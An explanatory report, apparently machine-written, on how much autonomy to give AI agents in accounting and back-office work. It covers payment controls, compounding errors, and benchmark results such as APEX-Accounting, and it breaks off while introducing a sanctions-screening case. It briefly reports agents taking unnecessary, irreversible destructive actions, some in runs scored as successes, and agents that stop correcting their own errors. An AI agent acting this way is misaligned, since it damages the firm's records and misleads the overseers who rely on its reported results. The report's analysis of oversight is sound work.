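# How much autonomy to give AI agents in regulated back-office work: accounting, audit, customer checks and claims

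## What an autonomy setting is and how back-office errors spread

Back-office work is the processing and record-keeping behind a firm's dealings with its customers. Staff in banks, insurers, public agencies and accounting departments pay suppliers, keep the books, check customers against sanctions lists and decide claims. Much of this work is regulated because a mistake can misstate a company's accounts, send money to someone the law forbids the firm to deal with, or deny a person a benefit. Firms have automated parts of this work for decades with software that follows fixed rules. They are now giving some of it to AI agents, which use tools to pursue a goal over several steps without instructions for each one.

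An autonomy setting is the rule for which actions an agent may take alone, which need a person's approval first, and which a person only reviews afterwards. To choose one, a firm has to know how often the agent makes mistakes, where a wrong result goes next, and how long it could go unnoticed. Most controls that catch such errors are older than AI, and they can fail in much the same ways whether a person, a rule-based program or an agent made the mistake.

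### One invoice from arrival to audit

Suppose a firm orders twelve office chairs at £400 each and the supplier sends an invoice for £4,800. The first step is capture, in which a person or software reads the supplier's name, the amount and the bank details and enters them in the accounting system. The next is coding, in which a clerk decides which account the cost belongs to. If the clerk codes the chairs as furniture, which is an asset, the firm spreads their cost over several years. If the clerk codes them as an office expense, the full cost reduces this year's profit. A manager then approves the invoice and the firm pays it. The firm makes one entry in its ledger, the running record of its transactions, when it accepts the invoice and another when it pays. At the end of the period, accountants turn the ledger's totals into financial statements, and an outside auditor tests whether those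 statements are fair.

The main check before payment is the three-way match, in which staff compare the purchase order, the record of goods received and the invoice. According to AccountingCoach's *Accounts Payable Process*, the firm records the invoice as a debt and schedules it for payment only when all three agree. If only eleven chairs arrived, the match fails and staff cut the bill to £4,400.

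No one person should handle an invoice from start to finish. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards* tells federal managers to divide authorising, recording, reviewing and handling assets among different people. Accountants call this segregation of duties. In everyday practice, one person prepares a transaction and another approves it. A clerk who could add a supplier, approve its invoices and release the money could invent a supplier and pay himself. If an honest clerk did all three jobs and typed £48,000 instead of £4,800, nobody else would be there to catch the mistake. Two employees can still defeat the rule by colluding, and a small office may lack the staff for it and need other controls instead.

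GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000) describes a further layer of checks in US federal practice. An official in the unit that ordered the goods confirms that they arrived and met the specification. A separate certifying officer then confirms that the payment is legal, funds are available and the amounts are correct, and can be personally liable for a wrong payment. An agent that captures, codes, approves and pays would hold all of these duties.

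### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. The examples below apply these levels to the chair invoice.

| Level | User's role | How the work divides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | A clerk processes the invoice and asks the agent to suggest an account |
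| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent drafts entries for routine invoices while the clerk handles disputed ones and edits any draft |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise or preferences | The agent works through the batch and asks the clerk whether the chairs count as furniture or expense |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for blockers and for sign-off on consequential actions | The agent captures, codes and matches, then waits for a manager before it releases the payment |
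| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user has activity logs and an off-switch | The agent pays the supplier, and the manager can read about it afterwards |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before each action, while a weak one may run unattended on a narrow task. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. In accounting, an agent that can only read invoices and write draft entries can run all night with little risk. If it were also given payment credentials, the same agent at the same level of autonomy could empty a bank account. A usable autonomy setting therefore has to specify which actions it covers as well as a level. One invoice process may well use several levels, such as 5 for capture, 3 for coding and 4 for payment.

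Other frameworks have adopted the five-level scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, uses it to sort a firm's in-house agents by risk and requires stricter controls at the higher levels.

Level 4 seems to suit payment processes because it resembles the approval step that finance departments already have. Feng and colleagues recommend it for work with many lower-stakes decisions, but they raise two difficulties. Users may lose interest and approve actions without looking, a form of automation bias, and the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. A fixed threshold, such as requiring approval for every payment above £5,000, would leave less to the agent's judgement. But it would still let through the chair invoice, as well as a £200 invoice on which someone had changed the supplier's bank details.

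### Before, after, or only a sample

A human checkpoint is a defined point in a process where a person must review or authorise the work before it continues. For an invoice, a firm can hold the payment until someone approves it, or pay first and hold a later stage, such as closing the month's books, until someone reviews the payments. At either checkpoint, the reviewer can check every invoice or a random sample.

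US agencies used all of these arrangements long before AI agents existed, and GAO's payment guide records the terms as they stood in 2000. Examination before payment was the norm. Under "fast pay", agencies paid first and verified receipt of the goods afterwards, on invoices up to $25,000, and only where distance made earlier checks impractical. The supplier had to have a good record with the agency and to have agreed to replace anything unsatisfactory. For invoices up to $2,500, agencies could examine a random sample. GAO's test for sampling was a plain inequality:

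cost of examining the sample + expected losses on unexamined invoices < cost of examining every invoice

Applying the inequality means accepting some wrong payments in exchange for cheaper checking. US law also permits this trade-off, since the statute on govinfo lets an agency head adopt sampling where it saves money and protects officials who rely on that sampling in good faith.

Under GAO's current standards, managers should consider preventive controls, which act before an error occurs, ahead of detective controls, which find it afterward. A detective control works only if someone corrects the error in time. Review after the fact can therefore suit a coding mistake, which an accountant can reverse with one entry, but it is a poor safeguard against sending money to a stranger's account.

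A check can miss a case it should have stopped or escalated, or it can raise a false alarm by stopping a harmless one. Suppose 100 invoices in a batch of 10,000 are wrong, and a check stops 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the good ones. It catches 90 errors and misses 10, but it also stops 495 good invoices, so about 85% of the invoices sent to the reviewer are fine. Tightening the same check to catch the last 10 errors would normally add false alarms, and loosening it to reduce the reviewer's work would add misses.

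Handing the check to another AI model does not remove the trade-off. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on judging records of agents at work on programming, computer-use and science tasks. Each model tended either to flag correct runs or to miss real failures. None found the first mistake in more than a third of the failed programming or computer-use runs. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task did better and was more balanced, which suggests that the skill can be learned, though the study did not test it on invoices.

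### Errors along a chain of steps

An invoice passes through many small steps, and an agent can make a mistake at any of them. The simplest model assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, so it gets all *N* right with probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. At 99% accuracy per step, 82% of invoices with 20 steps would be free of mistakes, and nearly one in five would contain at least one. The share free of mistakes would be 98% at 99.9% accuracy per step and 36% at 95%.

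*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls this "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Errors are often not independent, because each step works on what earlier steps produced. In the programming runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

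Some of that jump may come from task difficulty rather than from one error causing the next. Hard tasks produce more mistakes at every step, so mistakes would cluster in them anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) raises this caution about most evidence of this kind. It also cites an experiment that comes closer to showing that earlier errors cause later ones. Researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, planted wrong answers in the record of earlier steps, and saw later accuracy fall.

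For the same overall error rate, bunched errors leave more runs clean than independent errors do, but the spoiled runs contain more mistakes each. In a simple model where each step depends only on the one before, the programming figures imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run. At that rate, about 53% of 20-step runs would be clean, compared with 37% if errors were independent. A reviewer who finds one error in an invoice should therefore go back over the rest of it.

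*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found a gap in the same direction. It tested 19 models on simulated business-software tasks, singly and in chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks. Multiplying the single-task success rates predicted that 41% of the longest chains would succeed, but 74% did. That figure excludes two of the eleven scenarios, in which no model completed the full chain; including them lowers it to 61%. Part of the gap arises because the grading checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on. In a ledger every posting counts, so 74% probably overstates how often the models would succeed at accounting work.

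Wan and colleagues ran each task five times, and these repeated trials may matter more to a finance department. Across the 19 models, the share of tasks a model completed at least once ranged from 85% to 92%, but the share it completed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. One successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle the ten-thousandth invoice correctly, and a failed payment run cannot be retried without consequences.

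Whether an early mistake survives depends largely on whether anything exposes it. After a first mistake, the programming agents in Rahman and colleagues' data still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed errors that the agents' own reasoning had overlooked in 76% of cases. Computer-use agents usually detected the mistake but had less feedback for checking a fix, and they solved only 19% of tasks. In 84% of failed runs across the two fields, the last step looked correct. In invoice work, a wrong unit price fails the three-way match within seconds, but a wrong account code produces no error message, so the chairs stay recorded under office expenses until a person notices.

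### Errors in stored records

An error in one task can also affect later ones. If capture puts the wrong bank account into the supplier's permanent record, every later payment to that supplier will go to the wrong account. The three-way match won't catch this because it compares goods, quantities and prices, not bank accounts. Coding errors can spread the same way when an agent codes a chair invoice by copying how the firm coded the last one.

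*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), which classifies the ways agents fail on long tasks, describes how these errors spread. A missing filter or a wrong identifier puts an error in an intermediate table, later steps reuse the table as if it were correct, and the output is internally consistent but wrong. So if a ledger agrees with the reports accountants draw from it, that is weak evidence that either is right.

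Agents can also damage records they were only supposed to edit. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, even the strongest models of that spring had corrupted 25% of the content on average. The errors were sparse but severe, and nothing showed that they had occurred. Many accounting systems offer some protection by making users correct a posted entry with a new one instead of overwriting it. Spreadsheets and supplier files often have no such protection.

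### One fault, many cases

The most damaging errors in a high-volume process are correlated, meaning that one fault makes many cases wrong in the same way. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for audit firms by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), identifies unsuitable prompt templates as one likely source. Many systems build their instructions to the model from templates that designers wrote in advance. If a template omits the rule that furniture is an asset, the agent will miscode every chair, desk and cabinet the firm buys.

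Independent errors and faults that affect a whole batch can produce the same average number of errors. Suppose a firm processes 10,000 invoices a month, each with an independent 1% chance of error. About 100 will be wrong every month, seldom fewer than 70 or more than 130, so the firm can plan its staffing to handle them. Now suppose that the invoices are otherwise perfect, but each month there is a 1% chance of a fault that spoils the whole batch. The average is still 100 a month, but the firm typically sees years of clean results and then 10,000 wrong invoices at once.

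Sampling reliably catches faults that affect most items but often misses rarer ones. If a fault affects every invoice, a reviewer will encounter it in the first one they check. If it affects one invoice in a hundred, a sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time.

Correlated error also weakens the rule that one party prepares and another approves. Two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, in which case the second approves the first's error. FRC guidance says a model can usefully review its own output if its instructions set different priorities for the review, and that a different model, with different biases, may catch what the original missed. Neither kind of review helps much if both agents read the same faulty supplier file.

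### How much error a process can bear

Error tolerance is the rate and size of uncorrected errors that a process can bear, given the laws that govern it, the losses errors cause and the chance of repairing them. Few back-office processes have a stated tolerance, but financial reporting sets one through materiality. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors set a materiality figure for the financial statements as a whole, then work to a lower figure, called performance materiality, so that small errors they miss are unlikely to add up to a material one. GAO's *FAM Volume 1* (2025), the US federal audit manual, uses both terms.

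Suppose the materiality threshold for the firm with the chairs is £1 million. One £4,800 invoice in the wrong account is far below that. But if a faulty template miscodes 400 such invoices in a year, the firm records £1.92 million of furniture as an expense and understates its profit by about £1.5 million, assuming it would otherwise have spread the cost over five years. A much smaller misstatement can also be material if it turns a loss into a profit or conceals a fraud.

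The direction of errors matters because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A hundred £500 errors in random directions will typically leave a net error of £5,000 or less, compared with £50,000 if they all go in the same direction. Overpayments also tend to last longer than underpayments, because a supplier will complain about being paid too little but may keep quiet about being paid too much.

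Rahman and colleagues audited their agents' runs and found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. Most destroyed files or data, and none was necessary for the task. Some occurred in runs that the benchmark scored as successes, so a firm that judged its agent only by completed invoices could miss similar damage.

Reversible errors get harder to correct the longer they go unnoticed. An accountant who finds the miscoded chairs in the same month corrects one entry. If the error is found after the year's accounts are published, the company may have to correct the published figures and explain the change. FRC guidance recommends placing reviews early in an agent's workflow because errors multiply and change form as later steps build on them, and finding one late can mean repeating the whole run.

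Materiality protects people who read the accounts and is the wrong measure for anyone else. A refused claim of £300 is immaterial to an insurer but may be serious for the claimant. A process can therefore need several tolerances at once. Under GAO's standards, a lower tolerance calls for a more precise control, which generally means checking individual transactions rather than totals. A monthly comparison of furniture spending with the budget would expose the 400 miscoded invoices but miss a single payment of £4,800 to the wrong bank account.

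## Month-end accounting: agents working alone and accountants working with AI

To close the books at the end of each month, accounting staff finish recording the month's business, check the result and lock the period so that nobody can change it unnoticed. When researchers tested AI agents doing this work alone, the agents rarely got a hard task completely right. Researchers also found that accountants who used AI suggestions finished about a week sooner than those without AI. These findings are compatible because the accountants could change or reject the AI's suggestions.

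### How a close works

The firm that ordered twelve office chairs for £4,800 receives them on 28 March, but the supplier's invoice does not come until April. The firm already owes the money in March, so its accountant records an estimated debt, called an accrual, and replaces it with the real figure when the invoice arrives. If the firm expects the chairs to last five years, the accountant also records £80 of their cost as an expense each month. The accountant then compares the month's figures with the budget and earlier months, looks into any surprising difference, and passes the figures to a manager for approval.

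The main check in a close is reconciliation, in which the accountant compares two records of the same thing and explains every difference between them. Suppose the firm's ledger shows £50,000 in the bank and the bank's statement shows £54,770. The accountant finds a £4,800 payment that the firm has recorded but the bank has not yet processed, and a £30 bank fee that the firm has not recorded. Taking £4,800 off the bank's figure and £30 off the ledger's brings both to £49,970, so the account reconciles once the accountant records the fee.

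A bank reconciliation is strong evidence because the bank keeps its records independently, so the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both its records and the firm's. Comparing two records that the firm built from the same entries gives much weaker evidence. But a bank reconciliation checks only cash. If a firm buys chairs for £4,800, its bank balance falls by that amount whether the clerk codes them as furniture or as office expenses, so the reconciliation will pass either way.

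Totals can also agree when the books still contain an error. An accountant in a hurry can force them to match by posting an entry for exactly the unexplained amount, called a plug, without correcting the error. A reviewer therefore needs to see the explanation for each difference as well as the matching totals.

### One company's books for a year

In July 2025 Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, an early test of whether AI models could close the books of a real business. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, Penrose used a year of financial data from a subscription software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared the models' balances with a certified public accountant's. After the first month's close, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's.

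The later months went much worse. Every model accumulated errors, and overall balances were eventually off by more than 15%, or roughly half a million dollars, according to the Australian trade publication ifa. Models sometimes put transactions in the wrong category, or recorded them before working out what the source data meant. They then had trouble correcting the entries and eventually stopped correcting them, which led to more errors.

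An early mistake does this kind of damage because March's closing balances are April's opening balances. Suppose an agent records the £4,800 chair payment twice in March, so the ledger shows £4,800 too little cash. The mistake is easy to find in March because the unexplained difference equals one payment. If the agent closes the month anyway, April's ledger starts £4,800 short. If it then forgets to record a £1,300 payment in April, which overstates cash by £1,300, the unexplained difference shrinks to £3,500, an amount that matches no transaction in either month. The books look closer to correct than they did in March, but both errors are harder to find.

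A coding error carries forward too. If the agent codes the chairs as office expenses in March, the furniture account stays too low and each later month is missing its £80 depreciation charge.

If each month had added a new 1% error in the same direction, the balances would have been off by about 12% after a year. Penrose found they were off by more than 15%, so the later months seem to have added larger errors than the first. Earlier errors causing later ones would explain this, but so would harder transactions later in the year, and a test on one company cannot separate the two.

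The models Penrose tested are now several generations old, so its percentages are weak evidence of how current agents perform. Errors still carry forward, though, because each month's closing balances become the next month's opening balances. A firm that tries an agent on a single month will therefore see it at its best, before errors have built up. A firm that lets an agent run the close can limit the spread of errors by having a person review each month's balances before they carry over.

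### APEX-Accounting: ten companies and 160 tasks

A much larger test followed in July 2026. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade tasks for AI models, built it with Ramp, which is developing an AI platform for accountants. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes ten simulated companies, each at a particular month-end, with its own accounting system, spreadsheets and PDFs. Forty-two accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience wrote and solved 160 tasks about these companies. They planted contradictions in the files and kept a register of them.

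The tasks come in four kinds:

- 61 are reconciliations.
- 45 involve accruals and the schedules behind them, such as a table that spreads a cost over several months.
- 28 ask for an explanation of why actual figures differ from a budget or an earlier period.
- 26 involve recording transactions, bills and invoices.

An agent receives a short request like one a manager might give an accountant. It usually has to find the relevant files itself, about seven or eight per task, and apply the accounting method without instructions.

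Each of nine models attempted every task eight times, for a total of 11,520 runs. Experts had written an average of about 14 yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as whether the answer gives a certain total or identifies a certain error. Another AI model graded each final answer against these criteria.

Benchek and colleagues ran each model eight times on each task and report four measures of performance. The most lenient is the average share of criteria met, which gives partial credit. They calculate it from three of the eight runs. The other measures count only runs that meet every criterion. They are the chance that a single run is fully correct, the share of tasks that a model got fully right at least once in eight runs, and the share that it got fully right all eight times.

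| Model | Criteria met | Single run fully correct | At least one of eight correct | All eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

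Claude Fable 5 has the best figure in the first two columns, and a different model leads each of the others. No model got more than about four of the 160 tasks right every time. On 93 tasks, no model produced a fully correct answer in any run.

Most of the tasks were beyond Claude Fable 5, and it was unreliable on the rest. It solved 20% of all tasks at least once in eight tries, whereas it would have solved about 55% if it had had the same 9.5% chance on every task. Dividing the table's second column of figures by the third gives a rough success rate on the tasks that a model could do at all. For the three best models, that rate is between 36% and 47%.

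This inconsistency makes it hard for a finance department to decide which tasks to give an agent. If an agent always failed at accruals and always succeeded at reconciliations, the firm could hand over the reconciliations and keep the accruals. It can't divide the work that way when the agent gets the same reconciliation right one day and wrong the next. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, treat this inconsistency as their main result and the ranking of models as secondary.

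The all-eight figure is probably somewhat too low, however, because the grader sometimes fails correct work. It agreed with human experts on 97.1% of criteria, but it wrongly failed 21 of the 820 criteria that the experts counted as met. With 14 criteria per task, mistakes at that rate would cause about 30% of perfect answers to fail if the mistakes were independent, and few perfect answers would pass eight gradings in a row. The mistakes more likely cluster on a few ambiguous criteria, which would make the effect smaller. This problem affects the 21.5% figure less, since a model needs only one correctly graded success, and that figure is still low.

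A firm could use the inconsistency by running the agent several times and sending the task to a person whenever the answers differ. That would catch some errors but miss those the agent makes every time. Comparing two different models would also miss some errors, because both can make the same mistake. In one APEX task, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of a new lease as the total for the whole company. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 took a cost from the same wrong source and posted the same kind of incorrect entry.

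### A reconciliation that agreed and was wrong

Benchek and colleagues publish one run in some detail, from an eleventh company whose tasks they released as samples. It is a fictional Philadelphia law firm closing its books for December 2024.

Law firms often pay outside costs on a client's behalf and recover the money later. A firm that expects to recover a payment should record it as an asset, because the client in effect owes the firm the money. The law firm in the task records these payments in an account called client cost advances and in a separate, more detailed ledger. The task is to reconcile the ledger with the account and check whether the firm has correctly classified each cost as an asset or an expense.

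Muse Spark 1.1 compared the two records and found that both showed a balance of $0.00. It checked three other pairs of figures, including one from the bank account where the firm holds clients' money, and those agreed too. It found that three transactions worth $2,950 had the wrong label in the detailed ledger, but concluded that no dollar amounts in the accounts needed to change.

In fact the firm had paid $23,500 to contract attorneys on one client's case and recorded it as an expense when it should have recorded an asset. This coding error kept the payments out of both records, so both balances were zero and comparing them could not reveal the mistake. The firm's expenses were $23,500 too high, and its profit and assets were too low by the same amount.

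The agent came close to finding the mistake. It had already found the attorneys' bills when it considered whether the firm had wrongly expensed costs like these, but it was thinking of two other cases, whose files the firm kept elsewhere. It never opened the document that settled the question, an addendum explaining which costs the firm could recover from the client. Its final answer suggested that someone review the records of the two other cases, which were the wrong place to look.

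The agent met 11 of 24 grading criteria, or 46%. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the benchmark's public leaderboard page, lists some of those criteria, and two of them give credit for reporting that each balance is $0.00. An agent can therefore get points for confirming that the totals agree while missing the error that the experts built the task around. The 46% score doesn't mean that nearly half the work was done, because the firm would still publish the wrong profit.

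Many accounting systems can compare two balances automatically and show a green light when they match. A rule that let an agent close an account alone whenever the light was green would have missed the error in this case, because the light would have been green. A more useful check would trace each bill forward to the account where it should appear. Another would search the expense accounts for payments that mention a client's case. Both take more work than comparing two totals, and for both, someone has to know in advance what kind of payment might be missing.

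### Where the agents' reasoning failed

To find out why the best models failed, Benchek and colleagues examined 74 low-scoring runs from the top three. Accounting experts helped develop a list of failure types, and an AI model assigned each run to one of them. Fifty-three of the 74 runs, or 72%, failed because the agent reasoned incorrectly about information it already had. Ten failed because the agent did not find the right information, eight because it did not follow the instructions, and three because it planned poorly. None failed because the agent misused its software tools.

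In one of the reasoning failures, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular use. The organisation needed the donor's written authorisation to release the money, but the agent took a programme director's report as that authorisation. An accounting system would not flag the resulting entry, because its debits and credits are equal and its accounts are valid. A manager who saw only the entry would have no reason to object either. To catch the mistake, the manager would have to see the report and notice that the donor had not written it.

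Seven of the 74 runs failed because the agent forgot or contradicted its own correct result. Muse Spark 1.1, for example, allocated costs correctly, then adjusted the weights again and made the allocation wrong. A reviewer who read only the agent's early work would be reassured in such a case, so the review has to cover the final entry as well.

This pattern limits what better software around the model can do. Benchek and colleagues also ran eight of the models in a second set-up that they designed with Ramp to resemble a real accounting deployment. It gave the agent only the tools it needed, checked its commands before carrying them out and blocked repeated ones. The average score rose by 1.2 percentage points, and only one model, Grok 4.5, improved enough to rule out chance. These controls stop malformed actions, but the best models' mistakes were well-formed entries made on the wrong basis.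 The set-up did not include the accounting instructions, memory or audit features of Ramp's own product, so the result doesn't show how well that product works.

A tight spending limit can sharply reduce one model's performance and barely affect another's. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of criteria with a budget of $1 per task and 55.2% with a budget of $50, of which it spent about $32 on average. Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2% at $1 and gained less than five percentage points from the larger budget. A firm that tests an agent on a generous budget should therefore not cut the budget once the agent is in use.

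### Hard tasks, and no questions allowed

The APEX benchmark is a collection of tasks that were difficult for AI models in 2026, so its scores don't estimate how much ordinary bookkeeping an agent can do. Agents would score much higher on a month's routine invoices. The experts first wrote 599 candidate tasks, but leading models scored consistently high on them. To separate the models, Benchek and colleagues kept only companies with at least 16 approved tasks, took the 16 hardest from each, and chose the companies where three leading models did worst.

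Other tests show how much the choice of tasks matters. DualEntry, a vendor of accounting software, tried 19 general-purpose models on 101 workflows, such as classifying transactions and reconciling bank accounts. The best was 77.3% accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. DualEntry's August 2026 update, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting*, put the best of 42 models at 84.2%. DualEntry has a commercial reason to argue that models need accounting software around them, and Mercor and Ramp have commercial interests too. But even at 84% accuracy, someone would have to find and correct roughly one piece of work in six.

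Experts did much better than the models on the hard APEX tasks. To check the tasks' quality, Benchek and colleagues gave 20 of them to experts who had not seen them before. On 19, the expert's answer agreed with the official one on every criterion. This was a small check of the tasks, so it doesn't establish a human success rate, but the best model was fully correct in fewer than one run in ten.

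The benchmark also leaves out the skill of recognizing when to refuse a task or ask for more information, which matters a great deal for autonomy. Before choosing the hard tasks, the researchers removed 24 that called for one of these responses, because there were too few to score separately and a person would have had to be on hand to answer. Benchek and colleagues acknowledge that staff accountants use this skill constantly. The published scores would not distinguish an agent that failed most APEX tasks but stopped to ask a question each time, which would be slow but safe, from one that failed as often and posted its answers with confidence, which would be dangerous. A firm that plans to rely on an agent to escalate hard cases therefore has to test that separately, with cases in which key documents are missing or contradict each other.

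Mercor has since changed the test. By late November 2026 its leaderboard covered 100 tasks with 1,475 criteria, and the top score was 71.5%. The main score now averages four runs instead of three, and the grader penalises agents that hedge by offering several answers. Newer models may well account for much of the increase from 56.4%, but the two figures are not comparable because the test now has 60 fewer tasks and different scoring. Mercor still reports that the best models meet most criteria but fully complete only a small share of tasks at the first attempt.

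### Accountants who use AI suggestions

*Human + AI in Accounting*, by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, examines a more modest use of AI. The *Journal of Accounting Research* published it in 2026. Choi and Xie worked with a company that sells AI-based accounting software, which reads documents such as receipts, invoices and bank statements and suggests how to classify each transaction. The software also gives a confidence score for each classification, according to PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* The accountant can accept the suggestion or change it.

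Choi and Xie relied mainly on hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms and on surveys of 277 accountants about how they worked. The surveys took place in November 2024 and March 2025, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the working paper at length. Nine of the accountants worked for a firm that partnered in the research, and almost all the others used that firm's software. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that about 10% of those surveyed used AI every day and another 10% had never tried it.

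Accountants who used AI closed the month's books 7.5 days sooner. According to the blog post, the average close took about 21.6 days from the end of the month, so this brings it to about day 14, a reduction of 35%. These are calendar days, many of which an accountant may spend waiting for documents or working for other clients. AI saved less working time than that. Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, about three and a half hours in a 40-hour week, and more on talking to clients and checking quality.

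Another often-repeated result is that accountants with AI supported 55% more clients per week. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) adds that the number of different clients did not differ significantly. These accountants may have dealt with the same clients more often.

None of these comparisons proves that AI caused the difference, because the firms chose whether to use it. A well-organised firm might adopt new software early and also close its books early. In their trial registration for *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), Choi and Xie planned an experiment to address this problem. They intended to recruit about 300 accountants and assign 50 to work with AI and 50 to work without it. The working paper reported a pilot in which participants randomly assigned AI help categorised transactions faster and more accurately. This is better evidence than the comparisons between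 firms, but it concerns only one task within the close.

### Detail, speed and accuracy

Choi and Xie also report that the quality of the accounts improved, but their measure needs careful interpretation. Firms that used AI had 12% more "granularity" in their ledgers, meaning they sorted transactions into more accounts. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, gives the example of a firm that splits payroll costs into bonuses, benefits and meals. Seeing these separately tells an owner more about where the money goes.

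More accounts are useful only if the right transactions are in them. The measure of detail would rise if software corrected an error by moving the chairs from office expenses to furniture, but it would rise even more if software made the accounts worse by scattering similar chairs across furniture, equipment and repairs. The pilot experiment is therefore more relevant evidence on accuracy. Choi and Xie say that consistent improvements in quality also depend on good input data, active management of errors and careful supervision.

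Closing the books sooner can help or harm accuracy. An owner who sees March's figures in the middle of April can spot an odd payment while people still remember it. But fewer suppliers will have sent their invoices by then, so the accountant has to estimate more of what the firm owes. These estimates are called accruals, and "accruals and schedules" was the hardest category for almost every model in APEX. A firm that uses AI to close sooner may therefore need to spend some of the time it saves checking these estimates.

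More experienced accountants in the study seem to have divided the work along similar lines, giving AI more of the repetitive transaction coding and keeping more of the work that depends on judgement. According to the extracts in the blog post, one standard deviation more experience was associated with a 6% increase in the use of AI for categorising transactions and a 3% decrease in its use for accruals. These differences are small and don't show that the accountants made the best choice, but they fit the APEX results.

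### When accountants overrule the AI

A confidence score is meant to show the reviewer which suggestions to check. It works only if the software gives low scores to the suggestions most likely to be wrong and the reviewer acts on those scores.

Suppose the software classifies 1,000 transactions. It gives 900 of them a high score, and nine of those are wrong. It gives the other 100 a low score, and 30 of those are wrong. An accountant who checks only the low-scoring transactions and corrects every error there will remove 30 of the 39 errors by reviewing a tenth of the transactions, leaving nine. With the same software and scores, an accountant who reviews the same 100 transactions but accepts half of the wrong suggestions will remove only 15 errors, leaving 24.

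Choi and Xie found that more experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low. Less experienced accountants sometimes accepted a suggestion even when the software had marked it as uncertain. CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives, quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced staff may also "under-utilize the AI's suggestions". Both habits reduced what they gained from the software.

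Experience does not remove the problem entirely. MIT Sloan quotes a more general concern from the paper, that accountants still tended to follow the AI when it suggested diverging categories for uncertain transactions. This looks like automation bias, but a suggestion with a low score may still be the best available guess, and an accountant who has looked into it may rightly accept it. To tell sound acceptance from careless acceptance, a researcher would need to know the correct category for each transaction, and in a firm's ordinary records often nobody has established it.

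The study undermines the common assumption that human reviewers will catch errors in the cases software marks as uncertain. Reviewers may agree with the software even when it is wrong. A firm would do better to send low-scoring transactions to senior staff, or to have reviewers choose a category before seeing the AI's suggestion. It can also plant a few transactions whose correct category it already knows and count how many wrong suggestions each reviewer accepts. The threshold for a low score depends on how serious an error would be, which varies by process.

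Even a careful reviewer will miss the nine confident errors in the example if they check only transactions with low confidence scores. Those errors may be scattered and harmless, or they may share a single cause. The law firm's $23,500 would probably have been among them, since the agent's totals matched and its output indicated no uncertainty about the conclusion. A firm therefore also needs to check a random sample of the transactions with high confidence scores.

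All of this relies on a supply of experienced accountants, many of whom learned the work by coding transactions by hand. MIT Sloan asks how firms should prepare for a generation that has never done accounting without AI. Choi and Xie's surveys were four months apart, so they could not show whether juniors who accept uncertain suggestions learn to question them over time or get less of the practice that would teach them to.

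## Customer checks: clearing sanctions alerts

Accountants who use AI suggestions can still look up any transaction in the ledger, but bank staff who check customers against sanctions lists usually see only the customers flagged by a name search. Even a careful review of those cases won't reveal anyone the search missed. At Starling Bank, a British app-based bank, a faulty search left out almost the whole UK sanctions list for five and a half years.

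### Starling's search and its 39 names

A sanctions list names people and organisations whose money a bank must freeze. Banks check each new customer against the list, and recheck existing customers because governments can add names at any time. Starling ran these checks with conventional screening software, not an AI agent.

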